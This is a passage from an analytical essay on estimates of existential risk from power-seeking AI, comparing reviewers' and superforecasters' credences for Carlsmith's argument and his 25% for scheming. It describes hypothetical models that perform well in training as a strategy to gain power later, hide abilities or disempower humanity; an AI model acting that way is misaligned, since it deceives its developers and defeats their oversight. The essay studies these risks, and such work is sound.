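| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 | 44 |
| Ben Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 | 11 |
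| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 | 30 |
| Neel Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 | 9 |
| Nate Soares | 85 | – | 95, given premise 1 only | – | – | – | Over 77 | – |
| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | No answer | 2 | – |
| Anonymous 1 | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 | 2.3 |
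| Anonymous 2 | Over 99 | 50 | No answer | Over 80 | Far below 1 | Far below 0.1 | Below 0.001 | – |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 | 5.1 |

Half of the overall figures are 2% or less, and the other half are 3.5% or more. The lowest is Thorstad's one in five million, which Carlsmith later criticised, and the highest is nearly four million times that. Thorstad gave the first and last premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did. His result is so low mainly because of his answers to the third and fifth, and replacing each of those with Carlsmith's 40% raises it to about 0.7%.

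Soares objected to splitting the argument into so many steps, so his row shows probabilities for three steps instead of six. He gave 85% to the first premise and 95% to something like the third, assuming only the first. He then gave 95% to existential catastrophe from deployed power-seeking systems, which covers the rest of the argument. The three numbers multiply to about 77%.

Kokotajlo answered all six questions. His answers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. To reach 65% by multiplication, his answers would have had to average about 93%. Lifland's overall estimate of 30% matches the product of his answers, and he separately gave about 35% to 40% for any existential catastrophe caused by AI.

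The second anonymous reviewer gave mostly upper or lower limits. The summary spreadsheet lists "over 99%" for the first premise, with a note that the reviewer may have meant over 0.99%, so the intended limit is uncertain by a factor of a hundred. Another note raises the possibility that the reviewer misread the sixth premise.

### Adjusting Carlsmith's numbers

Aschenbrenner worked openly from Carlsmith's figures. He called the 65% for the first premise too high and said he "might put" 25% on it. For the second he wrote, "Joe gives 80%; that seems right to me," and he accepted the 40% and 65% for the third and fourth. For the last two he wrote "20%? (vs. Joe's 40%)" and "50%? (vs. Joe's 95%)". His overall estimate was about 1.3% with Carlsmith's 65% for the first premise, and about 0.5% with his own 25%.

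His main argument concerned the fifth premise. He expected countries, companies and other AI systems to keep a dangerous system in check, as they already do with one another. He suggested that the US Navy could stop shipments of computing hardware if necessary. Carlsmith replied that AI systems could compete with one another and still leave humans powerless, just as humans compete among themselves while chimpanzees have no say. This disagreement accounts for his probability being lower than Carlsmith's, but neither man explained why he chose his particular figure, 20% in his case and 40% in Carlsmith's.

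The 50% for the sixth premise comes closest to following a stated rule. Aschenbrenner argued that evolution, a crude process, had produced human morality, and that AI training might do as well or better. Since he saw no way to tell the two cases apart in advance, he took a "50% haircut" on the chance that disempowerment would be catastrophic. He also expected that any AI people allowed to take over would be only slightly misaligned.

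That second reason makes his last two numbers hard to separate. For the fifth premise, he says he mostly counted only catastrophic disempowerment. If he had counted nothing else, the sixth premise would have been true almost by definition, and a credence of 95% in it would have given about 1% overall instead of 0.5%. He noticed the problem and said he would have gone below 50% on the sixth premise if he had counted milder disempowerment in the fifth.

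### Long arguments and bare numbers

Garfinkel wrote thousands of words of argument, but he mostly gave his credences, such as 30%, 80% and 15%, without explaining how he reached them. He called the third premise the most important point of disagreement. Carlsmith's argument for that premise relies heavily on the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. Garfinkel replied that developers would consistently penalise violent or coercive behaviour in training, so an assistant would set out to conquer the world only if it had failed enormously to learn from that feedback.

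Garfinkel illustrated the question by comparing trousers with planes. Someone could make trousers explode by filling the pockets with gunpowder, but no normal way of making them would produce an explosion. A plane can easily crash if its makers are careless. He thought it was still an open question where making a useful AI that probably won't kill everyone falls between making a plane that probably won't crash and making trousers that probably won't explode. His 15% suggests that he thought AI was closer to the trousers, but he did not say why he chose that figure over 5% or 25%.

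He also had trouble with the fourth and fifth premises. A trillion dollars of damage could mean a financial crash, a pandemic or the collapse of one valuable company, and these imply very different dangers. He would rather have skipped the fourth premise and estimated the chance of disempowerment directly. He still gave the two premises 50% and 30%, which multiply to 15%. We don't know whether he would have said 15% if Open Philanthropy had asked him only about disempowerment.

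Garfinkel wrote that his answers "imply" an overall probability of 0.4%. Nothing in his review suggests that he checked this figure against a separate estimate of the conclusion, so it adds no evidence beyond his six credences.

### An estimate made without looking

Anchoring is a serious concern with these answers. Of the eleven reviewers who gave a number for the second premise, four gave exactly 80%, the same as Carlsmith. They may have agreed with him, or they may have had no strong opinion and kept his number.

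Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, tried to avoid this. In his summary of the power-seeking report for the Alignment Newsletter (2021), he said he had put in his own numbers without looking at Carlsmith's and got a 3% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. He then decided he had underestimated the fourth premise and would now say "something more like 4%". He attributed the remaining difference from Carlsmith's 5% to his greater optimism about remedies, and called such differences tiny compared with the overall uncertainty.

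To move his overall estimate from 3% to 4% by changing one premise, Shah must have raised that premise's probability by about a third, for instance from 45% to 60%. The Alignment Newsletter doesn't list his six credences or his reason for the change. If he had looked at Carlsmith's 65% before making the change, only his 3% estimate was free of its influence.

Even Shah's 3% is only partly independent of Carlsmith's 5%, because Shah used Carlsmith's premises, had just read his arguments, and worked in the same small research field. Still, it is better evidence than the four answers of 80% that someone else could reach a similar result without copying Carlsmith's. But it is only one case, and Soares and Thorstad read the same report and gave estimates far from 5%.

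### The superforecasters' two rounds

Open Philanthropy gave a $231,000 contract to Good Judgment Inc., which organises forecasts by superforecasters. The Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took it over when FTX collapsed.

In September 2022, 21 superforecasters reviewed the report separately, using almost the same form as the earlier reviewers. Good Judgment classed ten of them as AI experts and eleven as non-experts. The one new question on the form was whether multiplying their six credences gave a different answer from estimating the conclusion's probability directly.

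Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where superforecasters could challenge one another and revise their forecasts. Others who had not written reviews also took part. After a final round in May 2023, Good Judgment took the median of everyone's latest forecast on each question.

| | Carlsmith, 2021 | Range, September 2022 | Median, September 2022 | Median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
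| 1. Possible | 65% | 5% to 91.5% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 20% to 100% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Hard to make safe | 40% | 5% to 100% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. $1 trillion damage | 65% | 0.001% to 100% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 0% to 70% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 0.1% to 100% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 0% to 15% | 0.3% | 1% |

The ranges leave out a few answers that were not single numbers. One forecaster gave an overall probability of "20% or around 0%". Another gave two sets of forecasts, for two definitions of strategic awareness, and Carlsmith averaged them for the public spreadsheet. The original data listed a third forecaster at 0.01% on several questions. Carlsmith corrected those entries because he thought the forecaster's written review supported answers such as "less than .5%" or no answer at all.

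By May 2023, the superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, for which their medians multiply to 42% and his credences to 21%. They were far more optimistic about the last three, for which their medians multiply to 0.5% and his credences to 25%. Their overall estimate was only 1%, mainly because they doubted that dangerous AI would do enormous damage, and doubted even more that people would fail to stop it afterwards.

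They also answered questions that were not in the report. Their median probabilities of AGI were 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Conditional on AGI existing by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that loss of control over it will cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200. Carlsmith points out that their 40% for AGI by 2070 is compatible with their 80% for APS systems because the definitions differ, but he questions whether the difference justifies such a large gap.

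### One per cent or 0.2%

The six medians from May 2023 multiply to about 0.2%:

0.80 × 0.90 × 0.58 × 0.25 × 0.05 × 0.40 ≈ 0.002

The superforecasters' overall median was 1%, five times as high. This doesn't require anyone to have multiplied wrongly, because the median of several products need not equal the product of the medians. Suppose three people estimate the two premises of a short argument:

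| | First premise | Second premise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Ben | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Clara | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 18% |

All three multiply correctly and their median answer is 18%, but the medians for the two premises multiply to only 4%. Anna and Ben each have one high credence, and taking the median for each premise drops both. The error would go the other way if every 20% in the example were 80% and every 90% were 10%. The medians would then multiply to 64%, while the median answer would be 8%.

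The September forecasts show how large the effect can be. The medians from that round multiply to 0.9%, but multiplying each superforecaster's six credences and then taking the median of the results gives about 0.14%. The median overall forecast they actually gave was 0.3%.

About thirteen of the 21 overall forecasts match the product of the person's own credences in the premises, apart from rounding. Some of the others are much higher than the product. One forecaster gave the sixth premise a 10% chance if the other five are true, which limits the chance of all six to 10%, but gave 15% overall. Another gave 5% overall with premises that multiply to 0.007%. These forecasters may have included catastrophes that the premises leave out, or estimated the conclusion without consulting their earlier answers.

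The public spreadsheet has no individual forecasts for May 2023, so readers can't tell how much of the gap between 0.2% and 1% comes from combining medians and how much from people giving direct estimates higher than their own products. Different people may also have answered different questions. Between the two rounds, the product of the medians fell from 0.9% to 0.2%, while the median overall forecast rose from 0.3% to 1%. The superforecasters therefore became less worried by the first measure and more worried by the second. New people also joined between the rounds, so the changes may not be due to discussion alone.

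### Why Carlsmith moved only a little

Carlsmith published the results in October 2023 and said he had updated "somewhat" towards the superforecasters, but not heavily. Their written arguments had not persuaded him much, and without better ones he was unsure how far to trust their numbers, because their record on long-term questions is less proven. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people who had considered AI risk were less worried than he was.

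He was especially reluctant to defer on the sixth premise, which he considers largely a matter of ethics. The gap on that premise explains only part of the disagreement. If the superforecasters' 40% were replaced with his 95%, the product of their medians would still be only 0.5%, a tenth of his result.

Carlsmith also raised a good objection to his own position, which is that good forecasters may be better at weighing considerations than at explaining how they weigh them. Much of the disagreement is about how much weight to give considerations that both sides already know about. If he is right about forecasters, finding nothing new in their arguments is a poor test of their numbers. His arguments are a poor test of his own credences too, because the reasons he gives don't determine the percentages.

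He accepted that if higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, lower ones had to make him less worried. This follows from the averaging rule in his 2023 essay. He made no forecast in advance but thinks he would have expected lower numbers. The more confidently he expected them, the less they should have changed his view.

Carlsmith compared himself to experts in a separate project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes how 169 forecasters estimated the risks from various threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another over several stages. Their beliefs hardly converged. The median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the median domain expert gave 12%.

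Carlsmith writes that superforecasters come to lower numbers than he does "even after engaging in some depth with the arguments", and he treats this as evidence. A participant in the tournament objected in a comment that in their subgroup "barely any arguing happened" and people put much less effort into their estimates than readers would assume. The complaint doesn't apply directly to the Good Judgment project, where each of the 21 reviewers worked through a long form about one report. But it is a reason to read their reviews, most of which are public, before giving the medians much weight.

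### Agreement and disagreement as evidence

More discussion might not have produced agreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a follow-up study that brought together people sceptical of AI risk and people concerned about it. The groups were about 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and neither moved much towards the other. They looked for questions whose answers would soon bring their estimates closer, but expected one of the best to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

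Carlsmith's method gives everyone the same premises to estimate, but their numbers still differ widely. With the same arguments, the power-seeking report's headline figure would have been 0.00002% using Thorstad's estimates and over 77% using Soares's. Some of this spread comes from respondents reading the premises differently, as Aschenbrenner did with his narrower idea of disempowerment. They may therefore disagree less about the future than their numbers do, though nobody has measured how much less.

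Agreement on the final number can be just as misleading. Wallace and the first anonymous reviewer both came to 2%. Wallace gave only a 10% chance that APS systems would be possible by 2070, but a 95% chance of a trillion dollars of damage if dangerous ones were likely to be built. The anonymous reviewer gave 90% and 10% for the same two premises. If someone built an APS system next year, Wallace would have to raise his overall estimate about tenfold, while the anonymous reviewer's would hardly change.

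The separate credences are more useful for finding disagreements like this one than for settling on a single figure, because an average depends on whom Open Philanthropy asked. The median reviewer's overall estimate was nearly 3% and the median superforecaster's was 1%, and neither group was a random sample of people who understood the arguments.

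## Single estimates given without premises

When Carlsmith revised his estimate for the power-seeking report in May 2022, he published only the total. He did the same in 2023 with his 25% estimate for scheming. Without probabilities for the premises, readers can't see the kind of disagreement that separated Wallace from the first anonymous reviewer.

### The claim that gets 25%

Carlsmith's 25% applies to a hypothetical AI model that is somewhat better than humans, coherently pursues goals and is "situationally aware", meaning it understands that it is a model in training and knows what the training rewards. Its developers first trained it to predict large amounts of data such as text. They then trained it on varied, long real-world tasks using reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings determine what the training rewards.

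Carlsmith also assumes that AI development still broadly resembles that of 2023, and that nobody has tools for inspecting a model's internal reasoning well enough to catch it scheming. Given these assumptions, he is about 25% confident that the model will be performing well "in substantial part" as a strategy for getting power later, for itself or for other AI systems. A model with mixed motives can therefore count as a schemer.

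The 25% is conditional on developers training such a model. Someone who thought there was only a 40% chance of developers ever doing so could accept the 25% and put the chance that they train one and it schemes at 10%.

The claim is also about a single model, so it doesn't determine the chance that at least one of several models schemes. If developers train ten models and each has an independent 25% chance of scheming, that chance is 94%. But if whether they scheme depends entirely on one unknown fact about how training shapes goals, either all ten scheme or none do, and the chance stays at 25%.

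### What the 25% might contain

Carlsmith analyses three prerequisites for scheming:

- The model is situationally aware.
- It has goals that reach beyond the training "episode", the period over which training pushes it to get good results.
- It aims for reward during the episode because it expects this to bring power later, for itself or other AIs, and so to serve those longer-term goals.

These three could have been the premises of a chain. The 25% already assumes the first, so breaking it down would require a credence for the long-term goals and another for the strategy, given those goals. Two credences of 50% would give 25%, and 80% for one and 31% for the other would give about the same. Carlsmith gives no number for any of the three in "Summing up", the part of his report where he weighs all the arguments and restates the 25%.

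He does describe two conflicting considerations. If scheming is a good strategy for a wide range of goals, then goals that lead to it seem "scarily common" among those a model could end up with, and training might easily produce one. But when he pictures a particular model doing well in training, the explanation that it is scheming seems to him specific, because it requires several things to be true at once. The model must have kept long-term, ambitious goals despite its training. Getting reward now must also help with those goals, and it might not if training keeps changing them anyway or if the model has little prospect of gaining power later.

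The first consideration is what Carlsmith calls the counting argument, that far more goals would lead a model to scheme than would lead it to perform well for other reasons. Carlsmith explains why this count can't produce a probability by itself. Suppose there were 2<sup>100</sup> scheming goals for every other goal that performs well. Training changes a model in small steps, and if each step favoured the other goals enough to halve the remaining scheming ones, 100 steps would cancel the advantage, while a training run can have many millions of steps. So the probability depends on whether training works against scheming and how strongly, and he has no measurement of that.

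He therefore judged the conclusion as a whole. In footnote 13 of the scheming report, he calls the 25% a number from his gut and says he has not built a quantitative model of the considerations. He repeats both points in "Summing up", and in both places he says he would like to see other people try to build such a model. He still gives a number, partly because doing so forces him to bring the considerations together.

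### From 5% to more than 10%

In May 2022, Carlsmith added a sentence or two to the abstract, introduction and final section of his report on power-seeking AI, saying each time that his risk estimate had risen since April 2021 and was now above 10%. He left the six original credences, which multiply to 5%, unchanged.

If he had been certain that APS systems would be possible by 2070 and left his other premises unchanged, the product would have risen only to 7.9%. Adding the two percentage points he had allowed for scenarios outside the premises gives 9.9%, just short of his revised estimate. So he must have become more pessimistic about at least one later premise or about those other scenarios.

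The best clue to which premise accounts for the increase is in Carlsmith's exchange with Soares, who argued that an AI system able to do a trillion dollars of damage would probably be able to kill everyone. Carlsmith answered that he had been thinking about revising his credence in the fifth premise for this sort of reason. Doubling that credence from 40% to 80% would by itself bring the total to 10.3%. But he never says he made this change, and his 2023 essay attributes the increase to the fear he expected to feel once APS systems existed. That was a reason to distrust the total rather than any particular premise.

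"More than 10%" is also only a lower limit. Carlsmith gives no upper limit, so the estimate could be 11% or 60%.

In March 2023 he announced, in *[Linkpost] Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, that he had cut the report to less than half its length for a collection of essays. Oxford University Press published the collection, *Essays on Longtermism*, in September 2025. David Thorstad, the reviewer with the lowest estimate, was one of its three editors.

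### Ord's one in ten

The best-known single estimate of this kind comes from Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which predates both of Carlsmith's reports. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within the next hundred years at 1 in 10. The figure appears in a table of risks, alongside 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 6 for all risks together. Ord warned that any of his estimates could easily be too high or too low by a factor of three, which gives a range of about 3% to 30% for AI.

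Toby Ord explained his 1 in 10 estimate but did not calculate it from a model. He started from what he took to be the overall view of AI experts, that AI had about an even chance of outperforming humans at almost every task within the century. He then argued that nobody should be shocked if such systems took control of the future from us, given how hard it looks to align them with human values.

Ord put a number on the other half of this explanation in an interview about the book on the 80,000 Hours podcast, where he described the 10% as a 50% chance of creating something more intelligent than humanity, times a 20% chance of losing control of the future if we do. He offered this as a way of looking at the 10%, so he may have split the figure up afterwards to explain it. Even so, the split lets readers substitute their own probabilities. A reader who is 90% confident that such AI will arrive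 within the century, and who accepts Ord's 20%, would get a total of 18%.

Ord's 20% can be loosely compared with Carlsmith's original numbers, which implied a risk of about 8% if APS systems became possible. Some of the gap may exist because Ord was considering AI that beats humans at almost everything and allowing it a longer time to do harm.

### Whether long chains pull estimates down

Soares thinks Carlsmith's 5% is far too low and attributes much of the error to the method. An author who splits an argument into *n* steps and tries to look reasonably uncertain about each will tend to assign each step about 50%, which makes the overall probability about 1 in 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Whatever the argument is about, six steps give 1.6% and three give 12.5%. Soares points out that 5% lies between the two.

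Soares illustrates the mistake, which Eliezer Yudkowsky has called the "multiple-stage fallacy", with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. One result can't show that 2% was wrong, but Soares thinks the forecast went wrong because a candidate who gets through two or three stages that should have stopped him probably has some strength the forecaster missed, and that strength will help at the remaining stages too.

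Multiplying the separate probabilities of related steps can greatly understate the chance that they all happen. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI, and disaster requires three steps. Each step has a 90% chance of happening if the world is careless and a 10% chance if it is careful. The overall chance of each step is then 50%, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But once the first step has happened, the world is probably careless, so the second has an 82% chance and, if that happens too, the third has an 89% chance. The correct total is 36.5%, nearly three times as high.

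Carlsmith asks for conditional credences, so his method is mathematically sound, but people may not raise each credence enough to account for the earlier premises being true. Soares tested this on himself. His three credences for the short version of the argument had multiplied to 77%. When he quickly filled in all six premises, he got 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to about 69%. He had predicted that the longer chain would give a lower answer, but he knew what effect he was looking for, and the eight-point drop is small compared with the gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's.

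The reviewers' answers also count against a strong version of the objection, that working through six premises fixes the total near 1.6%. The reviewers all worked from the same argument, most of them through all six premises, and their totals ranged from far below 1% to well above 50%. Using six premises may still lower an estimate.

Soares also objected to Carlsmith's positive versions, in which humanity survives if any one of the premises fails. He thought the bias remained, because someone who is reasonably uncertain about six ways of surviving will conclude that survival is 98% likely. He suggested listing the things that must all go right instead. For instance, humanity might need at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. Credences of 50%, 75% and 60% would give survival a chance of only 22.5%. He used these numbers, which weren't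 his own estimates, to show that either outcome looks unlikely when it is made to depend on several conditions all holding.

Carlsmith found the example helpful but noted that it depends on humanity needing all three to survive. If humanity were certain to survive with all three and had a 50% chance if any were missing, its overall chance of survival would be 61% instead of 22.5%.

Eli Lifland, another of the reviewers, had a related complaint. He thought the premises prompt readers to ask whether a particular AI system would disempower humanity, when the harder question is whether the world can reach a state in which nobody ever deploys one that does. Even if twenty developers each had only an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one did would be 64%. Lifland compared this to a board game, where a good player works towards positions from which she is likely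 to win, rather than just avoiding a loss on the next turn. He suspected that very high credences might be justified for some premises, but that people avoid them because such numbers seem overconfident.

Carlsmith agreed that he could have said more about the need for such a state, but he thought that estimating the chance of a good outcome in general would bring in too many other issues, such as people misusing AI systems that work as intended. Lifland replied that one could ask which states would be stable enough to avoid catastrophe without asking whether they were ideal.

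### What a direct estimate can hide

Carlsmith accepts that multiplying many credences can introduce bias, but he argues that estimating the conclusion directly "risks hiding conjunctiveness, too", meaning that people may overlook how many separate things have to happen. In a comment below *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, he said he did not see giving up on subclaims as a solution.

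He gave Soares the example of a prediction that, next New Year's Day, you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. It would be a mistake not to multiply the probabilities in this case. He thinks every argument depends on a certain number of steps, and that the skill lies in finding those steps without inventing more. If Trump's talent as a campaigner would carry him through all six stages, a good forecaster would have made that talent a premise.

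For AI, Carlsmith considers three steps close to the minimum: advanced AI has to arrive, making it safe has to be a real problem, and people have to fail at it. He thinks reasonable people can be uncertain about each for largely separate reasons. For instance, the difficulty of the technical problem doesn't obviously depend on how soon the technology arrives. The most likely link he could find was that Yudkowsky's whole picture might be correct, so evidence for Yudkowsky's view of one step would also support his view of the others.

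Psychologists have evidence for the danger he describes. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was in 1983, and another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break was. The break can't be less likely than the break plus an invasion, but the second group gave higher estimates on average because the added detail made a better story. A direct estimate of AI catastrophe could go wrong in the same way, since an author who has spent months writing about how it might happen has a very detailed story in mind.

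So the two methods have known biases in opposite directions. We can't tell from the forecasts about Trump and Poland which bias is larger for a question like Carlsmith's. He makes a similar point in a footnote, that a flaw in one method of estimation doesn't show another to be better. His 25% for scheming is exposed to the danger he warned about in 2021. He seems to have been aware of this, since he remarks in the scheming report that it is hard to keep track of all the subtler conditions the idea of a schemer can involve.

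### What a reader can dispute

A critic can still challenge the 25% estimate by attacking the arguments for it or giving a different number. She can also reject its conditions, for instance by arguing that developers won't train models in this way, though that would make the estimate less relevant without making it wrong.

A reader can also test the 25% estimate against Carlsmith's other statements. He expects the risk to be lower if developers train models on shorter tasks, or if they search for harmful long-term goals and penalise them before a model understands its situation, and higher for more powerful models. He thinks a model is less likely to both scheme and actively undermine its developers, for example by hiding its abilities, than to scheme at all. A reader could dispute any of these claims, but he doesn't say how large any of these differences are, so she can't tell whether training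 on shorter tasks would lower the 25% to 20% or to 2%.

A reader who thinks the probability of scheming is 5% may doubt that models will have long-term goals, or doubt that scheming would serve those goals. She can't tell from Carlsmith's single estimate which of these doubts he shares, so she can't find the step at which they disagree.

New evidence causes the same difficulty. Suppose experiments convinced everyone that only 20% of such models would have goals reaching beyond the episode. If Carlsmith's 25% came from 80% for the goals and 31% for the strategy, it should fall to about 6%. If it came from 31% for the goals and 80% for the strategy, it should fall only to 16%. Readers can't tell which revision is right, so Carlsmith would have to make a new intuitive estimate.

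An author can avoid some of this by publishing premise credences and a separate overall estimate, as Kokotajlo did in his review. His overall estimate was higher than the product of his premise credences, and he attributed the gap partly to the multiple-stage fallacy. Readers can therefore see where he disagrees with Carlsmith and how much he distrusts the multiplication.

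## What the authors said their numbers did and did not mean

Carlsmith published each estimate with his reasons for giving a number at all and warnings about how to read it, whether or not he had broken the estimate into premises.

### Reasons for giving a number

Carlsmith preferred numbers to phrases like "significant risk" because they convey a best guess and help people find where they disagree. He later added that choosing a number forces an author to weigh everything together. Replying to a comment on the 2021 draft, he gave Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) as an example of an argument without numbers. The book can be read as a chain of premises, but Bostrom puts no probabilities on them, so readers can't tell how likely he thought doom was.

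People can still read the same number very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. This bewildered experts, and Narayanan and Kapoor would call people techno-optimists only if their estimate was about a thousand times lower. They conclude that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. But the example also supports Carlsmith, because if Khan had said only that she was optimistic, nobody would have noticed that she meant something unusual by it.

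### What Carlsmith disclaimed

Carlsmith says of his 5% estimate that small differences are "in the noise", that it moved between about 1% and 10% with his mood, and that it reflects his own views and not Open Philanthropy's. He doesn't think his premises are precise enough for a prediction market. He says the specific numbers are secondary to his main point, which is that there is a "disturbingly substantive" risk of losing control to AI systems within our lifetimes or our children's.

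He expressed that main point in the kind of phrase he thought numbers improved on, but readers can tell roughly what he meant by it from the 5%. Lowering his estimate to 4% would not have undermined the point, but accepting Thorstad's one in five million would have.

Readers can't tell from the warnings how far to discount the number, and Carlsmith's account of his uncertainty changed. In replies to comments on the draft, he said that low and high inputs gave a range of 0.1% to 40%. In the version with his May 2022 update, he gives a range of about 1% to 40% and doesn't mention the change.

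Carlsmith also distinguished a best guess from a figure to plan around. A commenter had worried that people in his field understate the risk to avoid sounding alarmist. Carlsmith agreed that the cautious approach was to focus on the higher estimates, but said he had tried to aim neither low nor high. His 5% therefore contains no safety margin, and a reader who wants one would have to add it.

### What the 5% and the 25% leave out

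Carlsmith's 5% is his probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070, and he notes that a later date would raise the number. His original credences gave a 35% chance that APS systems would not be possible by 2070, and a risk of about 8% if they were. If such systems were certain to become possible eventually, and the risk were the same for those that arrived after 2070, the total would rise to about 8%.

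The 5% is also a lower bound, because it covers only catastrophes in which all six premises are true. It leaves out, for example, a dangerous system that a company releases by accident, even though nobody found it attractive to deploy. The report adds only a percentage point or two for such cases, but in his replies on the draft Carlsmith said they made up no more than, say, half of the risk, which would allow a total of up to about 10%.

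Given Carlsmith's six numbers, 5% is a lower bound on his own credence in a wider claim. It doesn't mean that the risk is at least 5%, since his own low inputs gave about 1%. The wider claim covers only AI systems that seek power because of faults in their objectives, so it leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people.

His revised figure of "more than 10%" gives only a minimum. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had published a similar minimum in 2016, a probability of "at least 10%" for transformative AI within 20 years, and the commenter on the draft had complained about it. Readers of such a figure don't learn the actual estimate, and they tend to remember the lowest number in the range.

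The 25% is also not Carlsmith's probability that the model is deceptive or dangerous, since it covers only scheming. He warns that other models can behave much like schemers. A model might fake good motives only to get a high reward within the current training episode, or it might have power-seeking goals without trying to game its training at all.

### One number or a range

An imprecise credence has no single value even at a given moment, unlike an unstable credence, such as one that changes with the author's mood. Some philosophers think imprecise credences are the right response to poor evidence.

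James Joyce defended this view in "How Probabilities Reflect Evidence" (2005) and a 2010 sequel. Suppose a woman knows that one coin is fair but knows nothing about the bias of another. If she gives heads 50% for both coins, her numbers don't show that she knows more about the first. Joyce would represent her opinion about the second coin by a set of probabilities, like a committee whose members each have a precise view. She is more confident of one thing than another only if every member is. He thinks choosing a single number on such thin evidence amounts to pretending to have information she lacks.

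If the members of Carlsmith's committee held probabilities ranging from 1% to 40%, they would all agree that catastrophe was less likely than heads on a fair coin. But they would disagree about whether it was more likely than a double six on two dice (2.8%), so on Joyce's view Carlsmith would have no opinion on that comparison.

Adam Elga argued in "Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp" (2010) that no satisfactory rule for making decisions goes with such a set. His argument uses a pair of bets, adapted here to the range from 1% to 40% and ignoring the problem that money may be useless after a catastrophe:

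- Ticket A costs $10 and pays $100 if the catastrophe happens.
- Ticket B costs $80 and pays $100 if it doesn't.

Suppose a woman knows she will be offered bet A and then bet B. Buying both costs $90 and is certain to return $100, so refusing both would be foolish. But the members of her committee value A at anything from $1 to $40 and B at anything from $60 to $99, so a rule that lets her refuse any bet some member dislikes would let her refuse both. Nobody with a single credence would refuse both, because refusing A makes sense only if that credence is 10% or below, and refusing B only if it is 20% or above.

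Defenders of imprecise credences can reply that she should treat the two offers as one decision and avoid any plan that refuses both. Elga objects that whether she may refuse B would then depend on whether she took A, even though A is over and doesn't affect B's value. She could instead let one member of the committee decide every bet, but then she would act exactly as if she had a single credence.

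Elga's argument gives a good reason to settle on one number before acting, but it doesn't help anyone choose the number. An author reporting an opinion can publish both a number to act on and a range. Carlsmith does this, though he puts the range in a footnote.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a Future Fund contest, Bates calculates a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, but prefers to show a whole distribution of possible risks. He argues that averages mislead when the probabilities being multiplied are uncertain by orders of magnitude, and finds that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. A distribution shows how much further research might change the estimate, but someone deciding how much to spend on prevention still needs the average. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%, the chance of catastrophe is about 10%.

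### Whether governments should use such numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor, who are computer scientists at Princeton, do not object to academic forecasting, or in principle to probabilities for unique events. They object to governments relying on these forecasts, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they can examine. They consider three ways a forecaster could provide one:

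- Past cases: insurers can use records of earlier accidents, but nothing in the past resembles human extinction caused by AI closely enough.
- Theory: scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts and calculating how much energy would cause a global disaster. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and governance.
- Judgement: forecasters can appeal to their track records, but their estimates for AI differ enormously. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

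They also argue that you can't tell from a track record whether someone exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that reliably identifying the better one would take about a hundred million forecasts from each with a logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

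Those figures assume that the two people forecast different events. If they answered the same questions, luck would affect them both alike, and by a rough calculation about 100,000 questions would be needed with the logarithmic score. If every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. Such exaggeration is therefore easier to detect than those figures suggest, but the practical point still holds, because nobody has even 1,000 settled questions about catastrophes.

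The podcast Doom Debates, in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), accused the two of misunderstanding Bayesian epistemology, the theory that treats probabilities as degrees of belief. The criticism misses their argument, because they accept such probabilities and doubt only that P(doom) estimates are reliable enough for policy.

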